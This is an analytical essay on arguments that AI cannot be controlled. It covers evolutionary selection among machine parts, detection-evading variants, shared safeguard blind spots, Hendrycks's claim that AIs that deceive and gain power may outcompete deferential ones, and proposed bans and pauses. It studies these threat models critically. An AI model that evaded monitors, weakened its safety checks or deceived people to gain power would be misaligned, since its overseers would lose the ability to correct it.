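Ellen gives a good reason to worry about undetected variants. When a controller removes the harmful variants it can see, it leaves more room for the ones it can't, so correction itself selects for variants that escape detection. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic in much the same way. A post on Redwood Research's blog, written with Westover and Khandelwal, describes a related danger for AI systems that people modify many times. If developers keep judging the changes by the same unreliable tests, alignment may wear away even though every change passed. The post adds that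 this will not always happen, and the danger comes partly from tests that stay the same. Controllers are in a better position if they look for harm in new ways, but they have to keep finding new ways to do it.

The variant might also weaken the controls. Safety systems use energy and materials, and they stop the machinery from doing some things that would help it grow. Ellen expects selection to remove these systems, and compares them to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. In the model, such a variant gets its advantage s from having fewer safety checks. Controllers can hold it back like any other variant, but only if they inspect the checks as well as the machinery.

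Ellen objects to calculations that treat a gene's selective advantage, s, as a constant. In 2007 Yudkowsky estimated that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage would take an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, if it spread at all. But a gene's value depends on its surroundings. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects its carrier against malaria, but gives no benefit in a city without malaria. A variant may also be slightly harmful for centuries and then be the only one to survive a severe drought.

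This exposes a gap in the model. If a disaster destroyed every part that lacked the harmful variant, the 98 parts in a million that had it would become the whole population at once. Keeping a variant rare is therefore less secure than eliminating it. However, a machine's operators can store copies of its original design and rebuild from them after a disaster, which no species can do.

### Whether correction has to fall behind

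Petillo's version of the argument has nine steps, and the fifth is that keeping an AI to its original goals takes more control than any system could ever have. Supporters and critics in the comments agreed that the dispute depends on this step. Petillo says that proving it is beyond the scope of the post.

Ellen's argument is that a control program works only through computation, sensors and actuators, whereas evolution works through every physical effect the machinery has on its surroundings, as *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025) explains. Evolution can therefore succeed in places the controller doesn't monitor, even if the controller is much cleverer. Ellen also relies on the claim behind the hashiness model, that interactions multiply faster than the capacity to control them.

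In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo turned this last claim into a formula:

y = x^a − x^b.

Here x is the AI's capability, y is its effect on the world (positive if good), a is how fast the power of the control system grows with capability, and b is how fast the number of things to control grows. If a is 1 and b is 2, an AI with capability 10 has an effect of 10 − 100 = −90. If a is 2 and b is 1, its effect is +90. The formula clarifies the disagreement, but the answer depends entirely on whether b is greater than a. Petillo has seen arguments from control theory that b is greater, but found them too complex to follow.

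People can also monitor the machinery without tracking every interaction, by directly measuring the things human bodies depend on, such as the air, the water and the temperature. Anything that slowly made the Earth uninhabitable would have to change at least one of these things. Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are misleadingly easy examples, because the machinery would need countless other conditions that its sensors and corrections could not cover.

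The history of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, supports both sides. Companies began selling these gases for refrigerators around 1930 and thought them harmless. Chemists didn't work out until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The harmful effect went unnoticed for more than 40 years, as Ellen would predict. But in 1987, before the damage had become catastrophic, governments agreed to phase the gases down, which they could do because people still owned the factories.

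Landry also argues for the fifth premise by applying what is essentially Rice's theorem to the question of whether an AI will stay aligned. This argument has the same weakness as the harm-checker proof, because it doesn't rule out designing one AI that engineers can prove safe.

### Porter's objection

The most detailed exchange about the argument is between Ellen and Mitchell Porter, in the comments on *The Control Problem*. Porter agreed that the needs of hardware would put pressure on machine societies, and found this a valuable way to look at the future. But Porter thought the argument showed at most that control is hard in practice, and that the claim of logical impossibility made it less convincing.

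Porter offered examples of creatures that resist such pressures. Parents can toilet-train an infant, so Porter asked why nobody could train a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Porter also noted that most Hindus in India have long chosen not to eat cows, although they could. Ellen answered that infants depend on adults and cows are useful to people, while self-sufficient machines could produce anything they got from humanity more efficiently themselves. Even if some machines left the Earth, others would stay, so nearly all of them would have to show restraint.

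That is true if each machine's own restraint is the only check on it. A society that polices its members can tolerate some who break the rules. In the model, controllers can contain a variant by removing a small share of its copies, provided they can find them.

Porter then suggests that a superintelligence could use many independent safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. With enough of them, failure might be so rare that nobody should expect it even over geological time. Ellen accepts that this method works for aircraft, where conditions are stable and engineers know what they must keep safe. But learning machinery keeps changing, and may come to do things that its original safeguards do not cover.

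The number of safeguards matters less than whether they fail independently. If each of ten safeguards misses one variant in ten, and the misses are independent, only one variant in 10 billion gets past them all. But if all ten share a blind spot that covers one variant in 1,000, adding more safeguards with the same blind spot cannot bring the miss rate below one in 1,000. Defenders of the argument point out that a panel blew off a Boeing airliner in flight even though the company and its regulator had tightened their checks after two crashes. Ellen's reply is therefore a strong objection to installing safeguards once and trusting them forever, but it does not show that new safeguards must always arrive too late.

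Near the end of the exchange, Porter pointed out that it is easy to describe toy worlds in which control succeeds. The small model with a removal rate of 2 per cent is one of them. The fifth premise must therefore be a claim about physics and engineering in this world, not a truth of logic, and it needs evidence. Ellen maintained that there are fundamental limits to what any system can control, but also said that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. A government might well agree, since it can refuse to take a risk without proof that control is impossible.

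### Factories that need their workers

Another critic asked why errors should build up until they kill everyone. Automated chip factories make errors all the time, but their workers survive because people and machines notice and correct them.

Ellen answered that deliberate correction is only part of the reason. A factory that killed too many of its workers would run out of willing workers, and it relies on thousands of other people to build its machines and supply its energy and materials. The economy therefore eliminates the most lethal factories even without inspections. Self-sufficient AI would not depend on people, so deliberate control would be the only protection left. Petillo similarly argues that people have a reason to protect nature because they would die without it, and that an AI made of silicon would lack that reason.

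This is a good argument that self-sufficiency is dangerous, and it resembles Kulveit and colleagues' worry that institutions will stop serving people once people are no longer needed. But dependence on workers has never protected them very reliably. Asbestos factories ran for decades while their workers developed fatal diseases, because the diseases took so long to appear. Deliberate control, through medical research and bans, ended the danger in many countries.

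Dependence can also be a design choice. People could keep some essential step in chip production for themselves, or an aligned AI could decline to automate it. Petillo replies that somebody else would then build an AI without the restriction. That may be right, but it is a prediction about competition between people. It would make the first premise hard to avoid without making the fifth more likely to be true.

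The danger Ellen describes also depends on the hardware. When asked about bioengineered creatures that did the work of advanced AI, Ellen replied that substrate-needs convergence would not apply to them, or only to a limited extent, unless they moved their minds onto machines.

### One AI in charge of everything

Several critics have asked whether a single aligned superintelligence could avoid the problem. It would have no rivals, and it could prevent anyone from building another AI, so it isn't obvious what selection would act on.

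In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, Ellen answers that a singleton is still a population, made up of a vast number of parts that differ slightly, wear out at different rates and help to make their replacements. Ellen argues that anyone who denies these parts would evolve must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has any advantage. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent such evolution. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite, makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so a cat is more likely to eat the rat and become the parasite's next host.

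But parts can evolve only if new parts inherit the differences between existing ones. Suppose one chip lasts twice as long as its neighbours. If the factory makes every replacement from a master design, the new chips don't inherit this advantage, and it disappears when the long-lasting chip breaks. Engineers can store the master design very reliably. If they keep three copies of each bit, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion, and adding more copies makes errors even rarer.

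Ellen has two replies. A quirk in a factory can affect everything the factory makes, including parts for the next factory, so hardware can pass on changes that aren't in any design. And a machine that has to adapt to a changing world must keep learning, so somebody or something will keep revising the design. One commenter therefore proposed splitting the system in two. A central controller, protected by many identical copies, would never change its goals, and it would direct other machines that could learn and adapt but could not survive without it. The controller would still need new hardware from time to time and would have to check it for changes. This looks like a difficult engineering problem, but the premises don't make it impossible.

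Another commenter thought that an aligned AI would switch itself off to protect people, because if people can work out that it won't stay aligned, so can the AI. Landry objected that this assumes the AI's concern for people lasts long enough and outweighs all its other goals. Petillo thought that whether this would work depended on timing. An AI still inside a laboratory could shut down cleanly, but once its parts had spread around the world, trying to shut them down might favour the ones that were hardest to stop.

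### Hendrycks on competition between AIs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has made a better-known case based on natural selection, and his argument allows for countermeasures. In the teaching slides *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2024), he argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will tend to be selfish, which will erode human control. The selection comes from competition, since companies and armies that hand more work to AI may beat those that don't, and AIs that deceive people and gain power may outlast those that defer to people.

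Ellen thinks this is roughly right but incomplete, because Hendrycks looks at competition between whole agents and leaves out selection among their parts. Hendrycks also reaches a different conclusion, and proposes to counteract selection by designing AI agents' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. In the small model, such measures would lower s, raise c or both. For example, a law that made companies pay for the damage their AIs caused would make harmful AIs less profitable and so less likely to spread.

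Selection does not always favour selfishness. Dogs evolved under strong selection, but people chose which ones to breed, and many breeds are gentle and obedient. Customers and regulators might similarly favour obedient AI, at least while they decide which AIs get copied and can tell real obedience from pretence. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* examines Hendrycks's claim that evolution would give AIs drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he could not see why Hendrycks found the argument so forceful, and asked for a formal model of the kind biologists and economists use. In 2026 another paper warned that AI could evolve in a Darwinian way, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replied that this was further off than the paper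 suggested.

### How long a guarantee has to last

A permanent guarantee is much harder to give than one for a century, because any constant yearly risk above zero makes failure almost certain eventually. Even extending a guarantee from 100 years to 500 requires cutting the yearly risk to about a fifth to keep the total risk the same.

Ellen has compared safe self-sufficient AI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is more apt the longer the machinery has to stay safe, but it is misleading for any limited period. No clock can run forever without new energy, but one can run for centuries if somebody keeps winding it. Controllers can also draw on new energy, information and ideas.

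One critic of Petillo's summary suspected that the argument relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo denied this, and Landry has spoken of the next few hundred years. Ellen asks only for a guarantee that the risk will stay below a low ceiling for about 500 years. The shorter timescale makes the argument more relevant, but selection then has to be fast enough to kill everyone within that time.

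Landry estimates that it would take less than 500 years. Ellen argues that machinery would evolve much faster than living things because it would start with abilities that people had already developed, copy software in milliseconds and hardware in weeks, and change its surroundings in larger steps, since the present Earth suits it so badly. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* (2025) adds that evolution is a physical process and isn't confined to the code that a machine runs. These are good reasons to reject a direct comparison with biology, but they don't support a specific number. By Ellen's count, organic life took at least 3.4 billion years to evolve a species that could wipe out humanity, and 500 years is about seven million times shorter. Ellen leaves the calculation of rates to others, and says that Landry and Anders Sandberg planned to work on it at a workshop but discussed other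 things instead.

Ellen's post offers a trend instead of a calculation. If energy use keeps growing as it has over the past thousand years, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use after 400 years would be about 136,000 times today's level, which is roughly the amount needed to produce that heat. But this is an argument against endless growth. It doesn't involve selection among machine parts and would apply equally to a civilisation without AI. The trend is also unlikely to continue undisturbed for four centuries, because it would kill everyone who kept it going.

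Other critics think selection could take far longer to have this effect. One expected selection to be so weak, and superintelligent AI so good at correcting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun destroys the Earth. The same critic thought that without AI, cultures devoted to having as many children as possible would take over human society within a few thousand generations, and Ellen largely agreed. If so, selection threatens human values in the long run with or without AI. Whether to build AI would then depend on how the risks with and without it compare over the same period, and a proof that AI is unsafe in the very long run would not be enough to decide.

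People could also obtain the guarantee in stages, by restoring the machinery to its original design at regular intervals. One commenter suggested a version of this, in which an AI might arrange its own destruction and leave people able to build a fresh copy. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage grows less than threefold in 100 generations, so a complete reset every 100 generations would keep it rare even if nobody detected it. The reset would have to replace hardware as well as software, and someone outside the machinery would have to keep the original design and be able to carry out the reset. That would be feasible while people still ran the chip factories, but much harder once the machinery could maintain itself without them.

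## How claimed impossibility proofs are judged

Porter and Ellen could agree on much about how machines might evolve and still disagree about whether anyone had proved anything. The same dispute arises over other arguments that people can't control AI. Readers who aren't mathematicians can judge much of the dispute by asking five questions, roughly in this order.

1. What exactly is the claim?
2. Does each step follow from the ones before it?
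3. Are the premises true of real systems?
4. Does the conclusion rule out something people need, or only perfection?
5. Does the proof depend on something nobody has proved?

Judging a proof starts with its exact claim, because nobody can test a premise whose meaning shifts. In Rudnick's argument, the meaning of "limit" shifted. Checking the steps is usually the easiest part. Most of the arguments covered so far have problems with their premises or with how much their conclusions matter.

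### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Experts can also accept a bad premise for decades. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the chance of each result. Some physicists hoped that particles had further properties, called hidden variables, that settled each result in advance, as the exact speed and spin of a tossed coin settle how it lands. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what many physicists took to be a proof that nobody could complete the theory by adding hidden variables.

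An electron's spin shows how the proof works. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let X be the spin along one direction, Y the spin along a direction at right angles to it, and D the spin along the direction halfway between them. In quantum mechanics, X + Y equals √2 × D, so measuring X + Y gives +√2 or −√2, about 1.41 or −1.41.

Von Neumann assumed that the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. This is true of every state that quantum mechanics describes. He applied the same rule to imaginary states in which hidden variables fix every result. Such a state leaves nothing to average, so the average of each quantity is simply its value, and the values must satisfy

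±√2 = (±1) + (±1).

The right-hand side can only be −2, 0 or 2. The equation therefore has no solution, and no such states exist.

The derivation is correct, but Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, identified the weak premise in 1935. The rule about averages is a fact about quantum states, and von Neumann had given no reason to extend it to states with hidden variables. The physicist John Bell made the same criticism in 1966, with an example much like this one. Measuring X or Y disturbs the other, so X + Y can't be measured by measuring both and adding the results. It takes a third experiment, with the magnet turned by 45 degrees, and its result doesn't have to equal the sum of the results the other two experiments would have given. Only the averages over many electrons have to add up, and hidden variables can meet that requirement.

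David Bohm had already published a counterexample in 1952, a theory with hidden variables that makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. But Hermann's criticism had appeared in a little-known philosophical journal, and for about three decades many physicists cited von Neumann's proof as conclusive. The philosopher Jeffrey Bub has since argued that von Neumann meant to exclude only a narrower class of theories. If so, the mistake lay mostly with his readers, who took the theorem to rule out more than it did.

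Bell published an impossibility theorem of his own in 1964. Its main premise is that nothing done to one particle can instantly affect a distant one. If that is true, no hidden variables can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Experiments later confirmed the relevant predictions, so a hidden-variable theory must give up the premise, as Bohm's does. The theorem taught physicists something about the world because they had good independent reasons to believe its premise.

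Arguments about AI can easily repeat von Neumann's mistake. For example, the claim that the number of harmful interactions always grows faster than a controller's capacity may describe many familiar systems, but extending it to every controller that anyone could build requires a separate reason. The claim may still be true, just as there might have been no hidden variables, but it would need support from outside the proof.

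### The CAP theorem and what engineers gave up

Ellen has compared Landry's conclusion to a more successful impossibility result, the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved two years later. They proved that no database that keeps copies of the same data on several machines can have all three properties the name stands for: consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Consistency means that everyone who reads the database gets the latest information, availability means that every working machine answers every request, and partition tolerance means that these guarantees hold even when the machines can't reach one another.

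The proof needs only two machines. Suppose an airline has one seat left on a flight and keeps its bookings on computers in London and New York. The cable between them breaks, and a customer in London buys the seat. Another customer then asks the New York computer whether the seat is free. That computer has received the same messages as it would have if nobody had bought the seat, so it must either give the same answer in both cases, and be wrong in one of them, or not answer.

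Engineers kept building distributed databases by choosing which property to sacrifice, and when. Amazon's engineers wanted customers always to be able to add items to a shopping cart, so they let separated machines accept changes and merged the versions afterwards, even though deleted items might reappear. A business that must avoid selling the same seat twice can refuse bookings until its machines reconnect. As a compromise, some cash machines that lose contact with the bank still hand out money, but only up to a limit, which caps what the bank can lose on each card.

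The two conditions in Ellen's version are machinery that keeps operating and learning by itself in many areas of life, and a control system good enough to stop that machinery from making the Earth uninhabitable. If nobody can have both, Ellen would give up the machinery. That choice makes sense if the conditions conflict. With the CAP theorem, anyone can see the conflict by imagining a broken cable, but Landry's critics dispute that self-sufficient machinery conflicts with lasting control.

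The cash machine example also suggests checking whether a theorem that rules out perfect control would still permit control with a known limit on the damage. If it would, people could argue about whether the limit was low enough.

### How critics received Landry's argument

Critics of Landry's work have argued more about whether it is a proof at all than about its individual premises. Christiano gave an early assessment in an online exchange with Ellen, after lightly reading, as he acknowledged, an essay by Landry. The essay claimed it was possible to know with complete certainty that no present or future technology could align a general AI. Christiano thought a claim this strong would be an exaggeration even about perpetual motion machines, whose impossibility is supported by many years of ordinary science.

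Christiano was willing to be persuaded by an argument of this kind, but he found no mathematics in the essay. It appealed to Rice's theorem and the halting problem, which he thought could serve only as an allegory, because the questions people care about are not literally undecidable. It also used a term from Landry's own philosophy, "IM triple", which he could not find defined in the essay. He expected that scientists in general would regard the writing as crankery, and suggested that the next step was probably to explain the argument more clearly.

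Christiano also applied the argument to the decision to have a child. He wrote that its long-run effects are hard to analyse, like those of any real decision, yet people can have children in acceptable ways. He saw no step in the essay that would distinguish the two cases. This is a useful test for any impossibility argument, because one that also rules out something people do every day must contain a mistake. Ellen's fuller accounts do offer a difference. A child needs the same air, food and temperature as everybody else, while self-sufficient machinery would not.

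Christiano accepted that people use the word "proof" for arguments they expect to be able to turn into proofs, with confidence ranging from near certainty to a reasonable hope. He did not think Landry's argument fell anywhere in that range. Another participant thought Christiano was asking for more rigour than people normally expect when someone talks about a new result.

A critic in a later discussion had made more effort to read Landry's work. Landry bases that work on his own 517-page book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*, which uses words such as "theorem", "axiom" and "proof" in unusual senses. The critic looked through a 134-page version but could not make sense of it, then read about 50 pages of Landry's articles and found them reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident. The critic expected any paper Landry wrote with Sandberg to be respectable, but thought it would probably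 prove something like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, with premises too strong for the result to matter much for real AI.

Ellen replied that nobody had claimed a mathematical proof. Landry had set out his reasoning in a formal notation that was not mathematics, and he and Ellen had stopped calling it a proof because readers misunderstood the word. Ellen noted that analytical philosophers and engineers who verify software also use such notations. They do, but their notations have public rules for what counts as a valid step, so a stranger can use the rules to find a mistake. Readers of Landry's notation have mostly had to ask Landry or Ellen what it means. Ellen wrote seven summaries of the argument, and each needed much one-to-one explanation before even a few patient readers understood it.

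Ellen also mentioned people who had taken the work seriously. Jim Rutt, a former chair of the Santa Fe Institute who is usually suspicious of metaphysics, read Landry's book and interviewed him in three podcast episodes. Sandberg spent about eight hours discussing the hashiness model with Landry and began working on a mathematical version of it. Ellen suggested that a crank would not have attracted such a collaborator. Sandberg's interest is a good reason to think Landry has raised a question worth formalising, but much weaker evidence that the answer will be the one Landry expects.

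Ellen has a stronger complaint that critics judged the argument by its style. A true argument from an outsider might well look strange, and busy experts will sometimes reject one by mistake. Ellen asked them to check whether the premises fit the world and whether each step follows, and to accept the conclusion if they found no fault. This procedure is fair, but nobody could complete it while the hashiness model had no finished theorem. Ellen's invitation to mathematicians also asked them not to look for flaws until they understood the model, since they might otherwise attack something Landry had not said.

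The organisers of the Limits to Control workshop, planned for three days in June 2025 at the University of Louisville, invited Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy to work on such questions together. Sandberg's planned talk on theoretical limits to control was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" When someone asked whether the workshop would discuss AIs that want people to control them, an organiser replied that the proposed talks were more about an AI's surroundings, and that control which depended on an AI's cooperation would not feel safe without very strong reasons to trust it. The organisers hoped the workshop might produce a better list of open questions, which suggests they thought the field was still far from a settled theorem.

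### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy's point that nobody has proved control possible raises the question of who bears the burden of proof. In a summary of his paper, von Wendt and Ellen place it on anyone who says the control problem has a solution. Ideally they want a constructive proof, which would present a working method instead of only showing that one exists. The critic who struggled with Landry's book placed the burden on Landry, because otherwise anyone could write something unreadable and complain that nobody had refuted it.

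These demands are compatible, because anyone who claims either that control is possible or that it is impossible has to support the claim. Someone who says only that nobody knows has much less to prove. Yampolskiy takes this position at one point, writing that the status of the control problem is not currently known with any degree of confidence. But he also writes that his paper shows the problem to be unsolvable, and the summary states flatly that no safe design for superintelligence exists.

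One reader of the summary objected that it offered poor arguments about two extreme kinds of control and no support for the claim that nothing in between could work. Linda Linsefors, who started the first AI Safety Camp, a research programme, thought the summary emphasised some of the weakest parts of the paper and gave too little weight to the paper's survey of impossibility results from other fields.

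Yampolskiy's argument also leaves open whether people could control a less capable AI and build nothing more capable. He analyses what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases to future work. He reasons that anyone who could control such a machine could also control simpler ones. That is right, but a proof that nobody can control the worst case would not show that nobody can control an easier one.

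For many inventions, one demonstration is enough to prove that the thing is possible, as one successful flight did for heavier-than-air flying machines. A demonstration cannot prove in the same way that AI can be controlled permanently, because a machine that has behaved well for ten years may still fail in the eleventh. Repeated failures do not prove that permanent control is impossible either, since the next design may work. People therefore have to decide what to do about AI before either side has proved its case.

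A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to give regulators evidence that the medicine is safe enough. The regulators don't have to prove that no safe medicine could exist. A similar rule for AI would need no impossibility theorem, though people would still disagree about how much evidence was enough.

### What a proof checker settles

Computers can now answer one of the five questions almost completely. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms or from results it has already accepted. Many mathematicians use one called Lean. In 2026 OpenAI released ten results by an AI model along with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking that the formal versions match the papers requires reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

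Those twelve statements still need careful reading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that having Lean proofs does not mean every result proves what it is supposed to. For example, if a programmer defined "safe" so loosely that every program qualified, Lean would accept a valid proof that a dangerous program is safe.

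Even an accurate formal statement may not describe the world. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes how an OpenAI model also solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which model how fluids move. The proof, which Lean has checked, shows that the equations can make a fluid's speed become infinite. No real fluid can do this. Water is made of molecules, but the equations treat it as perfectly smooth, so they stop describing it well long before its speed becomes infinite. The theorem is a fact about the equations, which engineers can still use wherever they match experiments.

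Rudnick's argument would be easy to put into Lean. If its premises were entered as axioms, Lean would immediately accept the conclusion that no human can limit a superintelligence. If a critic then added an axiom stating that some human can limit one with a locked door, the axioms would contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would also accept a proof that controlling superintelligence is easy, and it would not indicate which axiom to remove.

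A Lean proof based on the hashiness model would still be valuable, because it would end the argument over whether that part of Landry's work counts as a proof and let critics see its exact assumptions about the AI and its controller. It should also be easier to produce than when Ellen first asked for mathematicians, because AI models can now write long formal proofs themselves. Someone would still have to decide which mathematical condition corresponds to an effect that kills people, and defend that choice to readers who disagreed.

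### When a hardness assumption fails

Some impossibility arguments have clear terms, valid steps and plausible premises, but depend on an unproved assumption. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which a great many of these arguments had relied on. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called the refutation the week's big news in their blog, *Computational Complexity*.

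ETH concerns a problem known as 3-SAT. It starts from a logical formula with n variables, each of which may be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", with at most three variables in each. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice can take 2^n attempts. Researchers had found faster methods, but even for the best of them the exponent still grew in proportion to n. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this was unavoidable. In the exact form given in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), ETH is the claim that

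there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) × L^O(1),

where L is the length of the formula and L^O(1) stands for some fixed power of that length.

The order of the phrases matters here, as it does in the definition of the control problem. Under ETH, there is a single constant c for which no algorithm runs within the stated time. Refuting ETH therefore requires only that, for each c, some algorithm does, and the algorithms for different values of c can be unrelated. A stronger refutation would provide one algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

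Nobody has proved ETH, because a proof has to cover every possible algorithm. The published paper *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search* claimed to prove a similar result, that SAT, the general version of the problem, needs exponential time. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the proof fails because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. Anyone making claims about all possible controllers faces the same difficulty.

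Researchers assumed ETH without proving it. They typically took another problem, such as finding the smallest set of road junctions from which cameras could watch every road in a town, and showed how to translate any 3-SAT formula into an instance of it. Anyone who could solve the camera problem quickly enough could then solve 3-SAT quickly too. If ETH is true, nobody can solve 3-SAT that quickly, so the camera problem must also be slow to solve.

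Hundreds of studies depended on ETH, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that Daniel Lokshtanov, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. But Ryan Williams, who had co-written the criticism of the SAT proof, had publicly doubted ETH for years and told the news agency AFP that he felt vindicated.

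The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

With base-2 logarithms and a constant factor left out, the exponent is about 0.66n when n is 2^100, 0.13n when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02n when n is 2^1,000,000. It eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so ETH is false. Root.cz's Czech article *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean checked a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound also refutes ETH.

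The refutation has had little effect on anyone who needs to solve a real 3-SAT problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type can't beat the older ones on general 3-SAT until the formula has about 2^6000 variables, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. A claim about what happens as problem size grows without limit can therefore be false even if everything people see in practice is consistent with it. An impossibility theorem about unlimited growth may also be true without ruling anything out at the sizes that matter.

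Much of the work that relied on ETH can also be repaired. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)), for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this claim.

The translations from 3-SAT to other problems still work under the weaker assumption. For the camera problem, ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than n. The weaker assumption still rules out an exponent of n^0.99 or n^0.999, but it can't be used to separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor. For a problem about matching one network to another, ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than n log n, while Brunner and colleagues can rule out only n^(1−ε).

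A more cautious assumption can still be false. In *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture*, Abboud, Williams and Yu (2018) noted that most results about the limits of fast algorithms relied on one of three hypotheses, and that the evidence for them was only circumstantial. One was a stronger version of ETH, and the others concerned finding three numbers that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. They therefore based their own results on the assumption that at least one of the three was true, which seemed much easier to believe than any one of them. By the end of October 2026, all three had been shown to be false, so the combined assumption was false too.

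All three were impossibility claims of Yudkowsky's second kind, even though researchers had stated them with mathematical precision. Many talented people had looked for faster algorithms and seen no way to get them. Many have also looked for a way to control superintelligence and seen none, but they have had less time and have no exact statement of the problem.

A faster algorithm can't undermine the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, because that proof covers every possible procedure. Rice's theorem and the harm-checker proof are equally secure, though this doesn't make them more relevant to an insulin pump with a mechanical limiter. Part of Bernstein and colleagues' result about two agents with separate views is also secure, because it needs no unproved assumption.

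Agarwal's argument that exact verification of a neural network is slow in the worst case is conditional. It assumes that P and NP are different, which the refutation of ETH leaves open, so the argument still stands for now. Anyone who had used ETH to calculate a minimum time for verification would have to revise it.

Hopeful arguments can depend on hardness assumptions too. For example, a plan to keep an AI's weights secret by encrypting them works only if nobody can break the encryption in a reasonable time. NDTV reported that the refutation of ETH does not directly break existing encryption. But a plan that has to hold for 500 years would need its encryption to withstand every algorithm people or AIs discover in that time.

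## Proposed global solutions and the premises they deny

An impossibility proof does not apply if one of its premises is false, so anyone who hopes to control AI globally can try to make a premise false. Turchin and colleagues sort these attempts into four classes: governments could stop anyone from building dangerous AI, the first powerful AI could stop people from building others, many AIs could police one another, or people could become part of the AI.

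### A world without advanced AI

A ban on building superintelligence denies the premise, shared by nearly all the arguments, that the dangerous system exists. If nobody builds a superintelligence, nobody has to predict or correct one. A ban also blocks Landry's first premise, because machinery that people never build can't become self-sufficient.

Turchin and colleagues look for something scarce that developers need and that governments could withhold to enforce a ban. Chip factories are the scarcest. Each costs billions of dollars, and the world had about 200 in 2019. Closing them would end the supply of new computers, but the existing ones might already be enough to build advanced AI. Inspectors would then have to watch the world's large data centres, supercomputers and internet hubs, which numbered in the thousands.

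Suppose 2,000 sites could host a forbidden project, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting one in a given year. That makes two attempts a year on average. If inspectors stop 95 per cent of them, the chance that at least one succeeds within 20 years is about 86 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to stop nearly 99.9 per cent of attempts.

Turchin and colleagues consider a United Nations agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. It would need tighter and faster controls and the power to use force, which would in effect make it a world government. They think countries would accept this only after a spectacular accident, such as a computer virus that used machine learning to crash hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power stations. A nuclear-armed country acting alone could instead try to destroy the world's electronics with explosions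 high in the atmosphere. Industry would stop, many people could starve, and the survivors might later rebuild their computers and face the same problem.

Turchin and colleagues reject the whole class, calling a ban unethical because people would lose the benefits of AI, and ineffective because the pressure to build it is so intense. How much people would lose depends on when development stops. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier research for a couple of years. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Semafor's columnist argued that existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped at once. If so, a pause that left existing models in use would give up much less than a ban on all AI.

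### What one company's delay achieves

A ban has to cover every developer because any developer left out could still build dangerous AI. If the leading company would build it in 12 months and its closest rival in 15, a one-year pause by the leader alone would delay dangerous AI by only three months.

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the delay substantial because American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months.

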